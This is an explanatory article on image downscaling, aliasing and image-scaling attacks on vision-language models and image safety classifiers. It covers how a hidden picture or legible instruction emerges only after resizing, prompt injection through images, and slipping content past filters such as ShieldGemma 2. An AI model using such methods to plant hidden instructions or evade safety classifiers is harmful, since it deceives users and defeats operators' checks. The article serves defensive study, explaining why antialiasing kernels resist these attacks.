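# Image downscaling and aliasing as a security weakness in vision models and safety classifiers

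## How an image reaches a vision model

Image downscaling produces a version of an image with fewer pixels. Almost every system that passes pictures to a neural network downscales them first, either because the network accepts only one input size or because each extra block of pixels adds expense and computing time. The network therefore processes a different version of the picture from the one the user sees. The two versions usually show the same thing, but a picture that looks harmless at full size can show something else once it is downscaled, which makes this routine step a security weakness.

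Three effects can make the image a model receives look different from the one a person sees. The first is aliasing, in which the resize samples fine detail too sparsely and turns it into a false coarse pattern. Shrinking can also bring out broad shapes of light and dark that were in the original but that people overlook up close. Finally, shrinking erases small features. Better resizing software can prevent aliasing, but it does little about the other two effects, which any faithful reduction produces.

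Much of the current concern is about vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models all work this way. Preprocessing is everything done to turn an uploaded image file into the numbers such a model receives.

### From file to numbers

A 12-megapixel phone photo, 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high, arrives as a compressed file, usually a JPEG. The service first decodes it into a grid of pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so the grid contains 36 million numbers. The service also converts file formats and corrects the photo's orientation, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide mentions. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude receives no metadata, and only the first frame of an animation. A person watching an animated GIF therefore sees frames that Claude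 doesn't receive, even before the image is resized.

The service then resizes the photo to the largest size that keeps its proportions and fits the model's limits. Claude 4.7 and later models accept at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and at most 4,784 patches, where a patch is a 28×28-pixel square that the model handles as one unit. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) calculates that a photo this size is reduced to 2212×1659 for Claude, which is about 3.7 million pixels, or 31% of the original. The scaling ratio β, source size divided by output size along one axis, is 4000/2212, or about 1.8.

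The new height, 1659, is not a multiple of 28, so the service adds a blank strip along the bottom to bring it to 1680. This padding leaves the photo's content intact, but cropping removes some of it. Some pipelines shrink the short side to a target such as 224 pixels and keep only the central square. This photo would become 299×224 and then lose a quarter of its width.

For the arithmetic on the pixel values, open models are the better guide. Hugging Face's *Image Processor* page, from the company that maintains the Transformers software library, gives the name "image processor" to the component that does the work, and the usual steps Hugging Face lists are resize, centre crop, rescale, normalise and pad. Rescaling divides each value by 255. Normalising subtracts a fixed mean μ and divides by a fixed spread s:

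x′ = (x/255 − μ) / s

Normalising with μ and s both at 0.5 maps black to −1 and white to +1. Anyone who knows μ and s can reverse this, so normalising loses no visible content, unlike resizing and cropping.

The padded photo now divides into 79 × 60 = 4,740 patches, each holding 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. A separate network, called a vision encoder, usually converts these numbers into the internal vectors that a language model works with. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduced one family of encoders, describes the common approach as joining a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model and training the pair on image-and-text tasks.

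For example, the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 turns an 896×896 image into 4,096 vectors (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026), which the model then reduces to 256 (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Each of the 256 represents an area of roughly 250 by 188 pixels in the original phone photo.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that takes raw patches of 48×48 pixels and replaces the encoder with a single matrix multiplication. Other recent open models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, still use an encoder (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026). Even without an encoder, the 12B model still needs images to be resized because it works within a budget of image vectors.

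### Why models resize at all

The oldest reason for scaling is that many networks accept only one image size. Among image-recognition networks, VGG19 expects 224×224 pixels and Inception V3/V4 expects 299×299, so scaling is mandatory for them, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. Gemma 3 also takes a fixed size, 896×896. It scales the phone photo to that square with a β of 4.5 across and 3.3 down, which makes everything in the scene narrower. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that this results in "unreadable text, or small objects disappearing". To address this, Gemma 3 can optionally cut a large image into several crops and encode each one separately.

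Variable-resolution models limit the number of image vectors instead of fixing the image size. Gemma 4 lets the developer choose a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 vectors. It then computes the scaling factor that would just reach that maximum and rounds each side down to a whole number of 48-pixel blocks. By that rule, the phone photo becomes 1824×1344 pixels and 1,064 vectors at the largest setting, or 912×672 pixels and 266 vectors at 280. The photo keeps its shape, apart from small changes due to rounding. The chosen maximum determines how much detail the model receives, which can make a large difference to its performance. The 12B model's score on a test of questions about infographics rises from 58.7 to 88.4 when the maximum goes from 280 to 1,120.

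With flexible sizing, the number of patches or crops changes in jumps, so a trivial difference in image size can rearrange the whole input. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a one-pixel change in height switched a model from four crops to two and turned a right answer into a wrong one. Across seven models, one-pixel changes that crossed such a threshold flipped answers between right and wrong more often than nearby changes that didn't, by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

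The second reason for resizing is cost. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, with one token per patch, a thousand photos like this one cost about $19 after resizing. At full size, each would need 15,444 patches, and the thousand would cost about $62. Google's *Media resolution* guide lists Gemini settings that trade detail for lower cost, from 280 to 2,240 tokens per image, with a default of 1,120. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps all but extremely large images at their original size by default and rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels. The phone photo needs 11,750, so it is accepted at full size. A 6000×6000 image needs 35,344 and is rejected, though GPT-5.6's "high" setting would shrink it to 2,500 patches and accept it, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*.

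The third reason lies outside the model. Anthropic accepts images up to 10 MB through its own interface but only 5 MB through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to Claude. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists limits of 7 MB for a direct upload and 30 MB for a file already in Google's storage. Developers using these services therefore have an incentive to shrink photos before sending them, and Anthropic recommends doing so to reduce delay. A photo can thus be resized twice, by different software, and the model's documentation will describe only the second resize.

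### Three viewers of one picture

In many products, a safety classifier receives the photo in addition to the person and the main model. This is a model that classifies whether an image breaks a content policy. Google's ShieldGemma 2 is an open example. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025), it takes an image and a written policy, such as a ban on gore, and is used to classify whether the image violates the policy. Its output is a probability, computed from how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No", and the operator chooses the threshold. Hugging Face's documentation recommends using it to filter the images that go into a VLM or come out of an image generator. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists among current guard models, classifies text and images together.

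Classifiers have their own input sizes. ShieldGemma 2, a version of Gemma 3, uses the same 896×896 input. Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, which detects sexual images, builds on a network pretrained at 224×224. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used the nudity detector NudeNet in a setup that scales an image's shorter side to 800 pixels and caps the longer side at 1,333. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* page recommends 640×480 for its SafeSearch filter and warns that smaller images can lower accuracy.

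Here is what the 4000×3000 photo becomes for several possible viewers:

| Viewer | Picture received (pixels) | Scaling ratio β |
|---|---|---|
| Person at full size | 4000×3000 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | 4000×3000 | 1 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212×1659 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1824×1368 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4, largest budget | 1824×1344 | 2.2 |
| NudeNet | 1067×800 | 3.75 |
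| Gemma 3 and ShieldGemma 2 | 896×896 | 4.5 across, 3.3 down |
| Falconsai classifier | 224×224 | 17.9 across, 13.4 down |

Each product's developers choose which classifier to put in front of which model, and the two may receive images of the same size. For example, a ShieldGemma 2 filter and the Gemma 3 model behind it receive the same 896×896 image if the optional cropping is off. The person's row is also slightly idealised. Few screens can display 12 megapixels at once, so people often see a reduced copy too, until they zoom in.

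The three can disagree even without an attacker. Vohra and Xu give the example of a drone photo of a parking lot, 8000 pixels by 6000, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. A person who zooms in can name the car's colour. In Claude's copy the car is about 6 pixels wide. It would be a little over 2 pixels wide in the 896-pixel square of a ShieldGemma 2 filter, and about half a pixel wide at 224 pixels, which leaves at most a faint tint in the neighbouring pixels. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo. Only the third effect, erasure, occurs here. If the car were something a policy forbids, a classifier could pass the image even though it had correctly classified the pixels it received.

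### What the attacker controls

Attacks on this pipeline assume that the attacker controls only the image file, not the model's weights, the resizing code, the classifier or the user's question. Some attackers upload the file themselves to get something past a classifier. Others leave it on a web page or in an email for someone else's AI assistant to pick up, in which case the user is the victim.

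The second situation is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in untrusted material as an instruction. A VLM can read words in a picture, so a picture can carry such an instruction. If the words become legible only at the model's input size, the user has no chance to notice them. An image classifier may not help either. *ShieldGemma 2* says its model is not meant to detect harm that arises from the combination of a picture and text laid over it.

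In an image-scaling attack, someone alters an image so that its downscaled version shows something different. Quiring and colleagues find that the attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the network or its training data. For open models, the algorithm and size are public because anyone who runs the model has to reproduce them. An altered image can also do damage earlier if it ends up in a training set, where the network may learn from content that the people who checked the full-size images never saw.

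An image-scaling attack differs from the better-known adversarial example, which is an image with small changes computed to exploit a network's learned weights and push the network to a wrong answer. A person shown the exact pixels the network received would still identify an adversarial example correctly. An image-scaling attack can succeed without the network making any mistake. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that shows a cat at full size and a dog after the TensorFlow library shrinks it, so a classifier that receives the shrunken picture and labels it "dog" is correct.

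The same altered file therefore works against any network behind the same resize, whereas an adversarial example made for one network may not work on another. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples gives no protection, since the picture it receives can be a perfectly normal picture of a dog. The attack depends on the resize rather than the network's weights, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with adversarial examples. Nobody can tell from millions of learned weights how a network will err, but a resize is a short, fixed formula, and Quiring and colleagues could work out from it which source pixels determine the result.

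## What downscaling does to an image signal

The simplest resize keeps one pixel out of every β in each direction and discards the rest. This does little harm to an area of clear sky, because the discarded pixels are nearly the same as the ones that remain, but it can replace the weave of a finely woven jacket with broad bands that weren't in the original. The damage depends on how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, which engineers measure as spatial frequency.

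### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of an image pattern is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. In evenly spaced stripes, one dark stripe and one light stripe make a cycle. If each cycle is ten pixels wide, the frequency is 0.1 cycles per pixel. A slow fade across the whole picture has a frequency close to zero. Stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 0.5, the highest that a row of pixels can represent.

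Any image can be described in terms of frequencies, even if it has no stripes. Physically Based Rendering's *8.1 Sampling Theory*, a chapter of a computer-graphics textbook, explains that most functions are weighted sums of waves of different frequencies, each shifted by some amount. In an image, the low frequencies carry the broad structure, such as a bright sky above dark ground or the overall shape of a face. The high frequencies carry hair, fabric, small print and the exact position of edges. An abrupt edge requires waves of every frequency. Most natural images have their energy concentrated in the low frequencies, which helps explain why people can resize photos carelessly without noticing any problems.

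### The sampling theorem and its conditions

Preserving a wave requires more than two samples per cycle. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved that if a signal contains no frequencies above some limit W, then samples spaced 1/(2W) apart determine it completely. Intuitively, such a signal cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its fastest wave, so the samples miss nothing between them. Engineers now call this result the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. Shannon described it as common knowledge among communication engineers, and Mitchell and Netravali (1988), in *Reconstruction Filters in Computer Graphics*, quote a 1934 paper by Mertz and Gray that already gives the condition as a rule of thumb for scanning pictures.

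The Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate, is the limit above which samples no longer identify a pattern unambiguously. With one sample per pixel, it is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Downscaling by a factor of β spaces the samples β source pixels apart, which lowers the limit to 0.5/β cycles per source pixel. At β = 4, the limit is 0.125, so samples can unambiguously identify only patterns with cycles longer than 8 source pixels. At β = 10, the cycles must be longer than 20 source pixels. A wave exactly at the limit is ambiguous because the samples may all land on its peaks and troughs, or all land on the midpoints between them and miss the wave entirely.

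No real picture fully meets the theorem's conditions. The signal must contain no frequencies above the limit, and exact reconstruction uses infinitely many evenly spaced samples. A picture stops at its borders, and Shannon pointed out that a signal cannot be strictly limited in both frequency and extent. Sharp edges also break the first condition. In a photograph, the lens and sensor blur the scene slightly before the camera samples it, which removes some of the highest frequencies. Screenshots and computer-drawn text do not get this blur. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so even a perfectly smooth wave has small rounding errors before it is resized.

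Because of these shortfalls, almost every downscaled image contains some aliasing. The amount depends on how much energy the source has above the new limit, and it may be too small for a person to notice or to affect a network.

### How fine patterns fold into coarse ones

The frequency of the false pattern follows from a short formula. A wave of f cycles per source pixel, sampled every β pixels, appears in the output at

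|fβ − round(fβ)| cycles per output pixel.

The wave goes through fβ cycles between one sample and the next. Whole cycles return it to where it started, so only the leftover fraction affects the samples. A step of 0.8 of a cycle forward gives the same samples as a step of 0.2 backward, so the formula uses the distance from fβ to the nearest whole number, which is never more than 0.5. Spoked wheels in films can seem to turn backwards for the same reason.

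If f = 0.3 and β = 4, the wave advances 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 cycles between samples. Subtracting the nearest whole number, 1, gives an output frequency of 0.2. If the wave swings between black and white and the first sample lands on a peak, the output pixels are 255, 167, 24, 24, 167, repeating. Each cycle now spans 5 output pixels, or 20 source pixels, compared with 3.3 in the original wave, so the resize has produced a pattern six times as wide, at full contrast.

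Waves of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.45 cycles per source pixel also come out at 0.2. Of the four waves, only the 0.05 one is below the limit of 0.125, so it is the only one the small picture represents correctly. The other three are its aliases. The output row doesn't show which of the four was in the source, so aliasing is much harder to repair afterwards than to prevent.

Physically Based Rendering derives the same result from the spectrum, which describes how much of each frequency a signal contains. Sampling adds shifted copies of the spectrum at regular intervals. Wider spacing between samples brings these copies closer together. Once they overlap, high frequencies from one copy add to the low frequencies of its neighbour.

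This can happen by accident in ordinary scenes. Suppose a photo shows a fence with 300 evenly spaced slats across its width, and a resize reduces the photo to 290 columns by picking single pixels. The output has fewer than one sample per slat, so the fence turns into 10 broad bands, the difference between 300 and 290. Photographers call such bands moiré, and brick walls and striped shirts often cause them.

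An even simpler case is a row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 255, sampled at β = 2. Keeping every second pixel gives a flat black row, or a flat white one if sampling starts one pixel later. This matches the folding rule, which gives an output frequency of zero because 0.5 × 2 = 1 is a whole number. A person looking at the original stripes from across the room would see gray.

Image libraries can produce very different results with the same resizing method. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) applied nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest source pixel, to a synthetic 6 × 6 pixel image. The image library Pillow returned an all-black picture, while the OpenCV library returned an all-white one, because the two round positions differently. The image was an extreme case designed to magnify the difference, which is usually hard to see in real photographs.

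Averaging each pair of pixels avoids the arbitrary choice. Every pair contains one 0 and one 255, so every output pixel is 127.5, which rounds to mid-grey, wherever the pairs begin. A distant viewer would see a lighter grey, about 188, because image files store brightness on a curve. A pixel with a value of 128 gives off about 22% as much light as a white one, while the stripes average 50%. Most resizing software averages the stored values without correcting for the curve, so it makes fine high-contrast texture darker than it looks from far away.

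### Filtering before sampling

Averaging pairs of neighboring pixels is a basic low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in brightness and weakens fast ones. Antialiasing means applying such a filter before sampling to remove detail too fine for the output size. In practice, resizing software filters and samples in one step, computing each output pixel as a weighted sum of nearby source pixels. The weighting function is called the resampling kernel.

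How well a kernel works depends on what it does to each frequency. Averaging N neighbouring pixels multiplies the contrast of a wave by

|sin(πfN) / (N sin(πf))|.

For N = 2 and f = 0.5 this is zero, which is why the alternating row became perfectly flat. Most patterns don't cancel so neatly. Here is what averaging blocks of four does at β = 4, next to an ideal filter:

| Source pattern (cycles per pixel) | Output frequency | Contrast after averaging | Contrast after an ideal filter |
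|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 77% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 15% | 0% |

Averaging reduces the false pattern from the 0.3 wave to about a fifth of its former strength. Patterns just above the frequency limit of 0.125 come through much more strongly, and the filter also blurs a pattern at 0.10 that the output could have shown in full. Physically Based Rendering's *8.8 Image Reconstruction* calls this plain average, or box filter, "just about the worst filter possible", though it is far better than picking single pixels.

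The ideal filter would pass all frequencies below the limit and block all those above it. Its kernel is the sinc function, which has a central peak with ripples on both sides that shrink but never end. Computing each output pixel would therefore require every pixel in its row and column, including ones beyond the picture's border. Cutting the ripples off at some distance makes the filter usable, but it no longer separates the frequencies perfectly.

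Even with unlimited computing time, the sinc would still cause ringing, which is faint echoes of a sharp edge in the pixels beside it. Ringing occurs because the edge contains frequencies above the limit and the filter removes them abruptly. The filtered values overshoot by about 9% of the jump in brightness, so next to a black-and-white edge they fall below 0 or rise above 255, and the software has to clip them. In one of Mitchell and Netravali's test pictures, clipping left black spots at the top of a statue's head.

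Practical kernels are compromises, and *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) lists the common ones: the box, the triangle (called "bilinear"), the smoother "bicubic" curve, and Lanczos, a sinc that fades out after a few ripples. All of these kernels have to widen in proportion to β, because a larger reduction leaves room for fewer frequencies. Some popular libraries keep the width fixed by default, and image-scaling attacks depend on this.

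Every kernel trades blur against ringing and leftover aliasing, so people have tended to choose by eye. Mitchell and Netravali studied a family of bicubic kernels with two adjustable numbers. Nine specialists in graphics and image processing viewed pictures made with random settings and judged whether each looked blurry, ringing, marked by the pixel grid, or satisfactory. From more than 500 judgements, Mitchell and Netravali mapped which settings gave which result and recommended one from the satisfactory region. They say this setting is only fair at suppressing aliasing, and that another suppresses it strongly but looks needlessly blurred. Their test enlarged images instead of shrinking them, so the exact numbers don't carry over to downscaling. It still shows that the kernel people like best need not be the one that keeps false patterns out, and a designer protecting a classifier might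 reasonably choose a different kernel from one who wants attractive thumbnails.

The usual way to antialias is to stretch a standard kernel by β and rescale its weights so that they add up to one. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) proves that no physical lens and sensor, zoomed out, would produce the same series of smaller pictures as this rule. Resizing to half size twice also generally gives a different result from resizing to quarter size once. (Plain averaging is an exception at these ratios, because averaging pairs twice is the same as averaging fours.) So when two programs shrink a photo in turn, knowing the final size isn't enough to know what the model receives. Shocher derives kernels from the camera's own blur that do combine correctly over successive resizes.

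### Three effects of downscaling

Downscaling can create false patterns, make broad shapes more noticeable and remove detail, all in the same image. A badly downscaled photo of a brick wall, for example, may show moiré from the rows of bricks and lose the thin lines of mortar, while a large faded mural on the wall becomes easier to make out. These effects have different causes, and a better filter changes each one differently.

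Antialiasing acts directly on false content, because a fine pattern that the filter removes before sampling cannot fold into the smaller image as false content. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) tested this on images altered to change when shrunk. The altered images almost always fooled Inception, an older image classifier, when resized with the TensorFlow library's default settings, but almost never did when antialiasing was switched on. With antialiasing, one altered picture of a sloth came out as a slightly blurred sloth.

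The altered images targeted the default resize, so the test doesn't show how well an attack designed for antialiasing would work. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* argues that such an attack would have to change the source image extensively. The arithmetic supports this, because when every source pixel counts about equally, changing an output pixel means changing the average of a whole block, and a person who steps back from the full-size picture sees those averages too. Aliasing can hide content from a viewer at any distance because the output depends on only a few of the source pixels. Proper averaging prevents this, apart from the weak remainders in the table above.

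Coarse-scale content, by contrast, is already in the source, at frequencies low enough to pass through the filter. People overlook it at full size when sharp texture lies over it, and shrinking removes the texture. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied such pictures in *SMSP*, each 1000 × 1000 pixels with letters, digits or Chinese characters hidden in a scene or a noise pattern. The pictures had much more energy in the middle and high frequencies than plain images of the same characters, while the characters themselves lay mainly in the lower frequencies. At β = 4, an ideal filter would keep patterns of up to 125 cycles across such a picture, so it would pass the study's whole low band, which ends at 100 cycles, and block its middle band, which starts at 300.

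Ten people read the hidden characters about 99% of the time, often by squinting or moving back from the screen. Six VLMs from 2025 did very badly, although they read the same characters on a white background with 87.5% to 97.7% accuracy. Tu and colleagues then filtered out high frequencies, shrank the pictures and placed them on a white canvas of the original size. When Qwen3-VL-8B received several versions processed at different strengths, its accuracy on the illusions rose from 13.0% to 84.0%.

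One of their checks helps distinguish this effect from aliasing. They removed progressively more of the high frequencies, left the low ones untouched, and measured the attention of a widely used vision encoder across the image. Filtering alone, with no change in image size, raised the share of high-attention regions that lay on the characters from 59.6% to 73.7%. Aliasing cannot explain that increase because it requires sparser sampling. Adding the shrinking step raised the share to 88.3%.

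In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) found an even larger jump with plain resizing. Their 112 images contained hidden words or objects and were 512 to 1440 pixels on a side. When asked directly what was in the images, 11 VLMs recognised between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden content. After Li and colleagues shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised between 91% and 100%. Changing brightness and contrast instead made almost no difference.

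Shrinking the image further can hide the content again. Li and colleagues tested five models on an image containing the words "New York". All five could read the words at 32 to 128 pixels and none could at larger sizes, but two failed again below 32 pixels. This is only one image, but the result fits the theory. Hidden content has its own frequency range, and it is clearest in a downscaled copy when the copy's frequency limit falls between the content and the texture that covers it. Two viewers with different input sizes may therefore disagree about such an image even if both use excellent filters. Antialiasing can make the content easier to see, because it removes the covering texture more cleanly than picking single pixels would.

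Antialiasing prevents fine detail from folding by removing it, so fine print disappears along with the moiré. For example, averaging in blocks of four reduces a white line one pixel wide on a black background from 255 to 64. At β = 10, the line falls to 26, a dark grey that is easy to miss. A single white dot is averaged with black pixels in both directions, so it drops to 16 at β = 4 and to 3 at β = 10, which is practically black.

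Picking single pixels doesn't reliably preserve such details. At β = 4, there is a one-in-four chance that a sample lands on the line and keeps it at full brightness. Otherwise, the line disappears completely. Physically Based Rendering describes the same effect in animation, where very small objects vanish and reappear from frame to frame as they fall between samples. For a safety classifier, averaging at least fails predictably, because a faint mark gets fainter as β grows. With single pixels, moving the mark by one pixel can determine whether the classifier receives it at all.

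Shocher shows that enlarging a downscaled image restores its original size but not the frequencies that downscaling discarded, and that many different large images are consistent with the same small one. Any convincing detail an upscaler adds is therefore a guess. A 12-megapixel photo reduced to 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels left, about one for every 239 in the source, so most of its fine detail is lost whichever filter the software uses.

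## Image-scaling attacks and the pixels that a resize ignores

A resize that picks single pixels at β = 4 uses one source pixel in sixteen, so the other fifteen can hold anything without changing the small picture. An image-scaling attack exploits this by putting one picture in the pixels that the resize uses and a different picture in the rest.

### The first demonstrations

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) was the first published account of the attack. Its main example was a picture of sheep, 672 pixels on one side and 224 on the other. A sample program from Caffe, a software framework for neural networks, shrank it to 224×224 for the image classifier GoogleNet. The shrunken picture showed a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". In other examples, shrinking turned a sheep picture into a lynx and handwritten digits into different digits.

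In the preprint's example, a nearest-neighbour resize from 4×4 pixels to 2×2 keeps four of the sixteen pixels and discards twelve. Xiao and colleagues called the discarded areas "camouflaging regions" because they make up most of what a person sees at full size but don't affect the result. A larger image has more of them, which helps the attacker, although a very unusual size may raise suspicion.

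Large reductions were routine at the time. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took images of 200×66 pixels, while most of the cameras it recommended produced 1928×1208. Shrinking the whole frame meant a β of about 10 horizontally and 18 vertically. An application has no resizing step to attack only if its images always arrive at the model's input size, which a website that accepts uploads can't count on.

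### The two goals of an attack

The attacker wants the downscaled copy to match a chosen picture and the full-size file to keep looking like the original, harmless one. The difficulty is meeting both goals with the same pixels. Either goal alone would be trivial, since the attacker could upload the chosen picture to meet the first or leave the original unchanged to meet the second.

The goals also need different evidence. A classifier's output shows whether the downscaled copy came out as intended, but checking whether the full-size file still looks innocent requires human viewers, or at least a numerical measure of how much the file differs from the original. Several of the studies below provide strong evidence for the first goal but little for the second.

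Two years after the preprint, *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguished a strong form of the attack from a weak one. In the strong form, the attacker chooses both the full-size image and the downscaled one. In the weak form, the attacker chooses only the downscaled image, and the full-size file may look like nonsense. Later research has concentrated on the strong form because any reviewer would notice a nonsense image.

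### Tests on commercial services

The 2019 paper tested the default resizing methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and the attack worked on all three. Pixels in the downscaled copy could differ from the chosen picture by at most 1% of the brightness range. Xiao and colleagues didn't confirm the attack on two less common methods, area averaging and Lanczos, but warned that this didn't prove them safe.

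They then turned to four commercial image-recognition services, run by Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. None disclosed its input size or resizing method, but both usually came from a short list of common choices, and a few minutes of queries to each service were enough to infer them.

For the main test, Xiao and colleagues collected 935 photos in 17 categories, none of them sheep or anything like sheep. They cropped each photo to 800×600 and altered it so that the downscaled copy would show a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer for all 935. Azure, which returned several tags and a description for each image instead of a single label, tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

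The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and said they were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions when the paper came out.

This is good evidence that keeping the preprocessing secret didn't protect a service. It is weaker evidence that people would miss the hidden picture, because the results cover the services' answers but include no test of human viewers. Xiao and colleagues note that some pictures are hard to hide. For example, a black picture inside a white photo leaves visible dark dots. Cropping, blurring or rotating the file before the resize can also spoil the hidden picture, though they thought an attacker who knew about such a step could often allow for it.

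The problem extends beyond neural networks to web browsers, which also resize pictures. The paper shows altered images in five of them. Xiao and colleagues imagined a fraud in which two people open the same scanned contract in different browsers and read different terms.

### Counting the pixels that matter

By 2019, researchers knew that the attack worked on many resizing methods, but not what those methods had in common. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the scaling ratio β and the kernel width σ (the number of source pixels the kernel covers along one axis).

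The argument starts with a single row of n source pixels. The resize turns it into n/β output pixels, and each of these is a weighted sum of at most σ source pixels. So at most σ × n/β source pixels in the row can affect the result, which is a share of σ/β. The same holds for each column. A pixel counts only if the kernel covers it in both directions, so the two shares multiply. For a square image reduced to a smaller square, the share r of source pixels that can affect the output is

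r ≤ (σ/β)².

If the ratios differ across and down, the bound is the product of the two separate shares. Here is what it gives for a 2240×2240 image, about 5 million pixels, reduced to 224×224, so that β = 10:

| Kernel | Width σ | Source pixels per output pixel | Largest share of source used | Largest number of pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1% | 50,176 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 4 | 4% | 200,704 |
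| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 16 | 16% | 802,816 |

Even with the bicubic kernel, which uses the most pixels of the three, at least 84% of the image has no effect on the network's input.

A person may also notice nothing, because the resize uses only a small share of the source pixels. Suppose each output pixel corresponds to a block of 100 source pixels, and the attacker wants one output pixel to have a value of 50 when the original photo would give 200. With nearest neighbour, a single source pixel has to become 150 levels darker, so the average brightness of the block falls by only 1.5 levels out of 255. If a fixed bilinear kernel weights four pixels equally and all four become 150 levels darker, the average falls by 6. If all 100 pixels count equally, the average has to fall by 150, and the block looks as dark at full size as it does in the small copy.

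The attacker controls β by choosing how large a file to send, while the software sets σ. Doubling β divides the share of pixels used by four. This helps explain why the 2017 preprint recommended bicubic resizing as more robust than the defaults of the time. A fixed bicubic kernel covers more pixels than a bilinear one, but at β = 20 it uses no more than 4% of the image, the same as bilinear at β = 10, so the attacker only needs a bigger file to offset the wider kernel.

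The real share can be much lower than the bound, because kernels give most weight to pixels near their centre and little to those at the edge. Quiring and colleagues also found that at certain whole-number ratios in OpenCV and TensorFlow, the kernel's centre landed exactly on a source pixel. The neighbouring pixels then got a weight of zero, so a bicubic resize behaved like nearest neighbour.

The bound suggests that many of the images in the 2019 test on commercial services were poorly hidden. Resizing from 800×600 to 224×224 gives a β of only 3.6 across and 2.7 down, so a fixed bilinear kernel could use up to 42% of the pixels. Xiao and colleagues inferred that Baidu used bicubic resizing to 256×256. At those ratios, a kernel four pixels wide covers every pixel, so the hidden sheep may well have been visible.

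### Aliasing on purpose

The attack deliberately uses the folding described earlier. At β = 10 with nearest neighbour, the pixels that the resize keeps form a grid with one every 10 pixels. That is a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel, above the limit of 0.05 for that ratio. By the folding formula, 0.1 × 10 = 1 is a whole number, so the grid's frequency becomes zero and the separate dots merge into solid areas. Differences in brightness between the dots then form the hidden picture.

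Quiring and colleagues describe this as targeted aliasing, and it belongs to the first of the three effects. The hidden letters and words studied by Tu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues do not, because they were coarse-scale content.

### Kernels that widen with the scaling ratio

An antialiasing kernel widens in proportion to β. Its width can be written as σ = cβ, and β then cancels out of the bound:

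r ≤ (cβ/β)² = c².

Sending a bigger file no longer helps the attacker. For plain area averaging, c = 1 and the kernel uses every pixel at any ratio. The image library Pillow used c = 2 for bilinear and c = 4 for bicubic resizing, which gives bounds of 400% and 1600%. A figure above 100% means the kernel windows overlap, so the same source pixel is counted several times. With c = 2, each source pixel contributes to about four output pixels, so an attacker who changes it to correct one of them disturbs the other three.

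Widening also spreads the weight over more source pixels. At β = 10, area averaging and Pillow's bilinear method each give a source pixel at most about 1/100 of the weight in an output pixel, so altering a few source pixels barely changes the result.

To find out which libraries did this, Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three that were common in machine learning. The kernel widths in the versions they examined were:

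| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

The table is a historical comparison and doesn't show how these libraries behave now. In 2020 the difference mattered because Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all resized with "bilinear" by default, but Caffe used OpenCV's version, PyTorch used Pillow's, and TensorFlow had its own. At β = 10, PyTorch's default resize used every pixel of an upload, while Caffe's used at most 4%. A developer could lose Pillow's protection accidentally, for example by switching to a version of PyTorch's image tools that used OpenCV for speed. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* lists that version as vulnerable by default.

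That paper instead attributes Pillow's resistance to the library shrinking images in several steps. Quiring and colleagues read the code and found a single kernel that widens, which is the better documented explanation. The practical advice would be the same under either explanation.

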